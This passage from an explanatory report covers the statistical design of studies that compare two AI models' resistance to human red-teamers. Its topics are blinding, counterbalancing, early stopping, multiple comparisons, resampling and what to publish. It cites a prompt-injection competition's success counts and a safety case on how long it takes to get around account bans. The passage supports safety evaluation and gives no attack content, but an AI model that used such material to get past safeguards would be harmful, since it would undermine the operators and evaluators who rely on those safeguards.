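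The losses were also uneven, at 32% of the human sequences and 16% of Llama's. This could bias a comparison if the excluded attacks succeeded unusually often or rarely. Here the exclusions enforced the task's rule that a valid attack cannot change the story. A developer comparing two models should write such rules before the study, apply them without knowing which model was involved, and report the losses for each model. To keep 40 testers after losing 24%, the developer would have to recruit 53.

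### Keeping the comparison fair

Random assignment prevents the developer or the testers from matching easy goals with one model. The developer uses the counterbalanced design that Judd and colleagues describe, in which no tester pursues the same goal on both models. There are two lists of 30 goals. Half of the testers, chosen at random, use the first list on model A and the second on model B, and the other half do the reverse. Each tester makes one attempt per goal.

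The order of the attempts also matters, because testers improve and get tired. *Comparing methods to estimate treatment effects on a continuous outcome*, a simulation study of medical trials with several centres, recommends randomising patients in small blocks within each centre to keep the treatments balanced, and varying the block size to make the next assignment harder to guess. The developer can treat each tester as a centre and randomise the order of attempts on A and B in blocks of two or four, so that practice and fatigue affect both models about equally.

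Hiding model names prevents testers from trying harder against the model they expect to be weak. In the 2026 prompt-injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave the models different random names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by those names, so the model selected by default was effectively random. A model's writing style can still reveal its identity, so the developer should ask testers at the end to guess which model was which.

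Participants in the competition could switch models whenever they liked, and they did not put equal effort into each one even though the model names were hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000. GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main rounds. Having each tester make a fixed number of attempts on each model over the same period prevents a model from looking safe because testers gave up on it, or weak because they reached it after practising on other models.

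Equal effort is harder to maintain when one model's safeguards include banning accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that repeated bans leave red teamers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more volatile. It proposes leaving accounts open in the main evaluation and having a separate team measure how long it takes to get around the bans. The evaluator then adds that time to the time the main team needed.

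Testers should also not share tricks during the study. If 40 testers work in eight teams that pool everything they find, the study may provide little more information than one with eight independent testers. Dziemian and colleagues deleted exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but this misses copies with a few words changed. Asking testers to keep their methods private until everyone has finished is a better safeguard. If testers work in teams, the analyst should treat each team as one tester.

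Finally, the judges should not know which model produced a response, so that they aren't more lenient with a model they trust. Pfründer and colleagues had 349 people rate whether statements fitted a short summary of the story. They mixed the human and Llama rewrites with untouched originals, which showed what ratings a faithful statement would get. A developer can similarly mix responses from A and B with some that experts have already scored, which would also reveal whether a judge is stricter with one model.

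### Early looks and multiple comparisons

An analyst who checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first significant difference is more likely to report one that isn't real. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, two equally safe models appear to differ in about 14% of studies, and with ten checks in about 19%. Fixing the number of testers in advance and running the significance test only once, after they have all finished, prevents this increase.

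The developer may still want to stop early if B is clearly better. A group sequential test lets the developer check the results at a few planned points, but requires stronger evidence at each than a single test would. With the common O'Brien–Fleming rule and one check halfway, the developer can stop after 20 testers if the *p*-value is below 0.005. Otherwise, the developer continues to 40 testers and needs a *p*-value below 0.048. The overall risk of a false finding stays at about 5%, and the maximum sample grows by about 1%. If B's true failure rate is half of A's and the interaction is at its worst-case value, the chance of stopping halfway is about one in six. Studies that stop early tend to overestimate the gap, so the report should state when the developer stopped.

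Some tests remain valid however often the analyst checks the results, which suits public leaderboards that update continuously. However, they need much larger samples. For a benchmark of 12,032 questions, Kotawala calculates that one such test needs 2.15 times as many questions as a single planned test. The difference between one pair of models had a *p*-value of 0.00006 on the ordinary test but was not significant on the stricter one. For a study with a definite end, one or two planned looks at the results are a better choice.

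Testing many claims, like checking the results many times, raises the chance of a false finding. If the developer compares A and B separately on five kinds of harm, the chance of at least one false finding is about 23% when the models are equally safe and the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the five tests uses 1%. To keep 80% power, each test then needs about 49% more data, even though each kind of harm gets only a fifth of the attempts. For the 40 benchmark comparisons that Kotawala studied, the correction multiplied the required sample by 2.11 and raised the number of comparisons with too few questions from 11 to 14.

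The developer can avoid most of this burden by naming the overall gap as its one main comparison before the study starts. It can still report results for the five kinds of harm, either with corrected tests or as leads for further work. Kotawala also stresses declaring the set of comparisons before seeing any *p*-values, since an analyst who chooses the set afterwards can make it look small.

### Analysing the results

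The main analysis is a paired t-test on the testers' individual gaps. Suppose 40 testers complete the study, the failure rates are 10% for A and 5% for B, and the interaction matches the pilot's central estimate. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points. B's failure rate is between roughly 30% and 70% of A's, so the developer can say that B fails less often, but not that it fails at most half as often.

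Resampling by tester is a useful check because it does not assume that the gaps follow a bell curve. The analyst draws 40 testers at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, keeps all of each tester's attempts on both models, and calculates the gap. The analyst repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. Resampling individual attempts instead would ignore the link between attempts by the same person and usually make the interval too narrow.

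*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar effect with content raters. Accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the budget needed for a significant result. For one toxicity dataset, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20.

Resampling does not create new evidence. Pfründer and colleagues dropped a planned t-test on their resampled results because it would have treated each resample as an independent observation, making the result look more certain with every extra resample. Resampling also works poorly with few testers. With 40 testers, its interval is about 4% narrower than a t-test interval, but with five it is more than a third narrower.

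A logistic mixed model can adjust for goals that some testers attempted on A and others on B. It should include the tester-by-model interaction and, if the claim extends to other goals, the goal-by-model interaction. The developer should specify the statistical model in advance, along with a simpler version to use if the software cannot fit it.

Leaving out one tester at a time shows whether the result depends on a single person. Suppose one of the 40 testers succeeded on 70% of attempts against A and 10% against B. That person would account for 1.5 points of the five-point average gap, and the gap would be 3.6 points without them. The analyst should report this but keep the tester in the main analysis, because attackers like that may also exist outside the study. Kotawala ran a similar check on a benchmark with 14 subject areas. Six of nine comparisons between neighbouring models had too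 few questions, and that number stayed at six or fell to five whichever subject area Kotawala left out.

### What to publish

Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, the smallest detectable rates, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before deciding whether to release a model. This makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. Pfründer and colleagues registered their plan publicly and explained where they departed from it, so readers can see which analyses they had chosen in advance.

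Developers currently publish far less. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly trials depended on one another, so readers cannot calculate an effective sample size for any of them, even when they know the number of trials.

With exact counts, readers can also see how much a failure rate depends on the definition of a trial. In the 2026 competition, participants could see a model's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues published both totals and based their success rates on all attempts. That is the better choice because participants presumably submitted the attacks that looked promising.

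Kaur's reporting template has 22 entries and covers a single model with no observed failures. A comparison of two models needs a somewhat different list:

- who the testers were, how the developer recruited and paid them, and what access they had
- the goals, the definition of a trial, the number of attempts allowed and the rule for stopping
- the exact numbers of trials and failures for each model
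- how many testers attacked each model, how many attacked both, and how many the analyst excluded and why
- how the judges scored responses, and their error rates on a hand-checked sample from each model
- the gap with a confidence interval that allows for differences between testers
- the estimated skill share for each model and the tester-by-model interaction, with their uncertainty
- the smallest gap the study was designed to detect, its planned power, all early looks and comparisons, and any departures from the plan

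The developer should also publish a table with one anonymous row per tester, giving the number of attempts and successes on each model. For this study the table would have about 40 rows and reveal no attack methods. Readers could use it to recalculate the confidence interval, estimate the skill share and the interaction, and plan the next comparison without running their own pilot.
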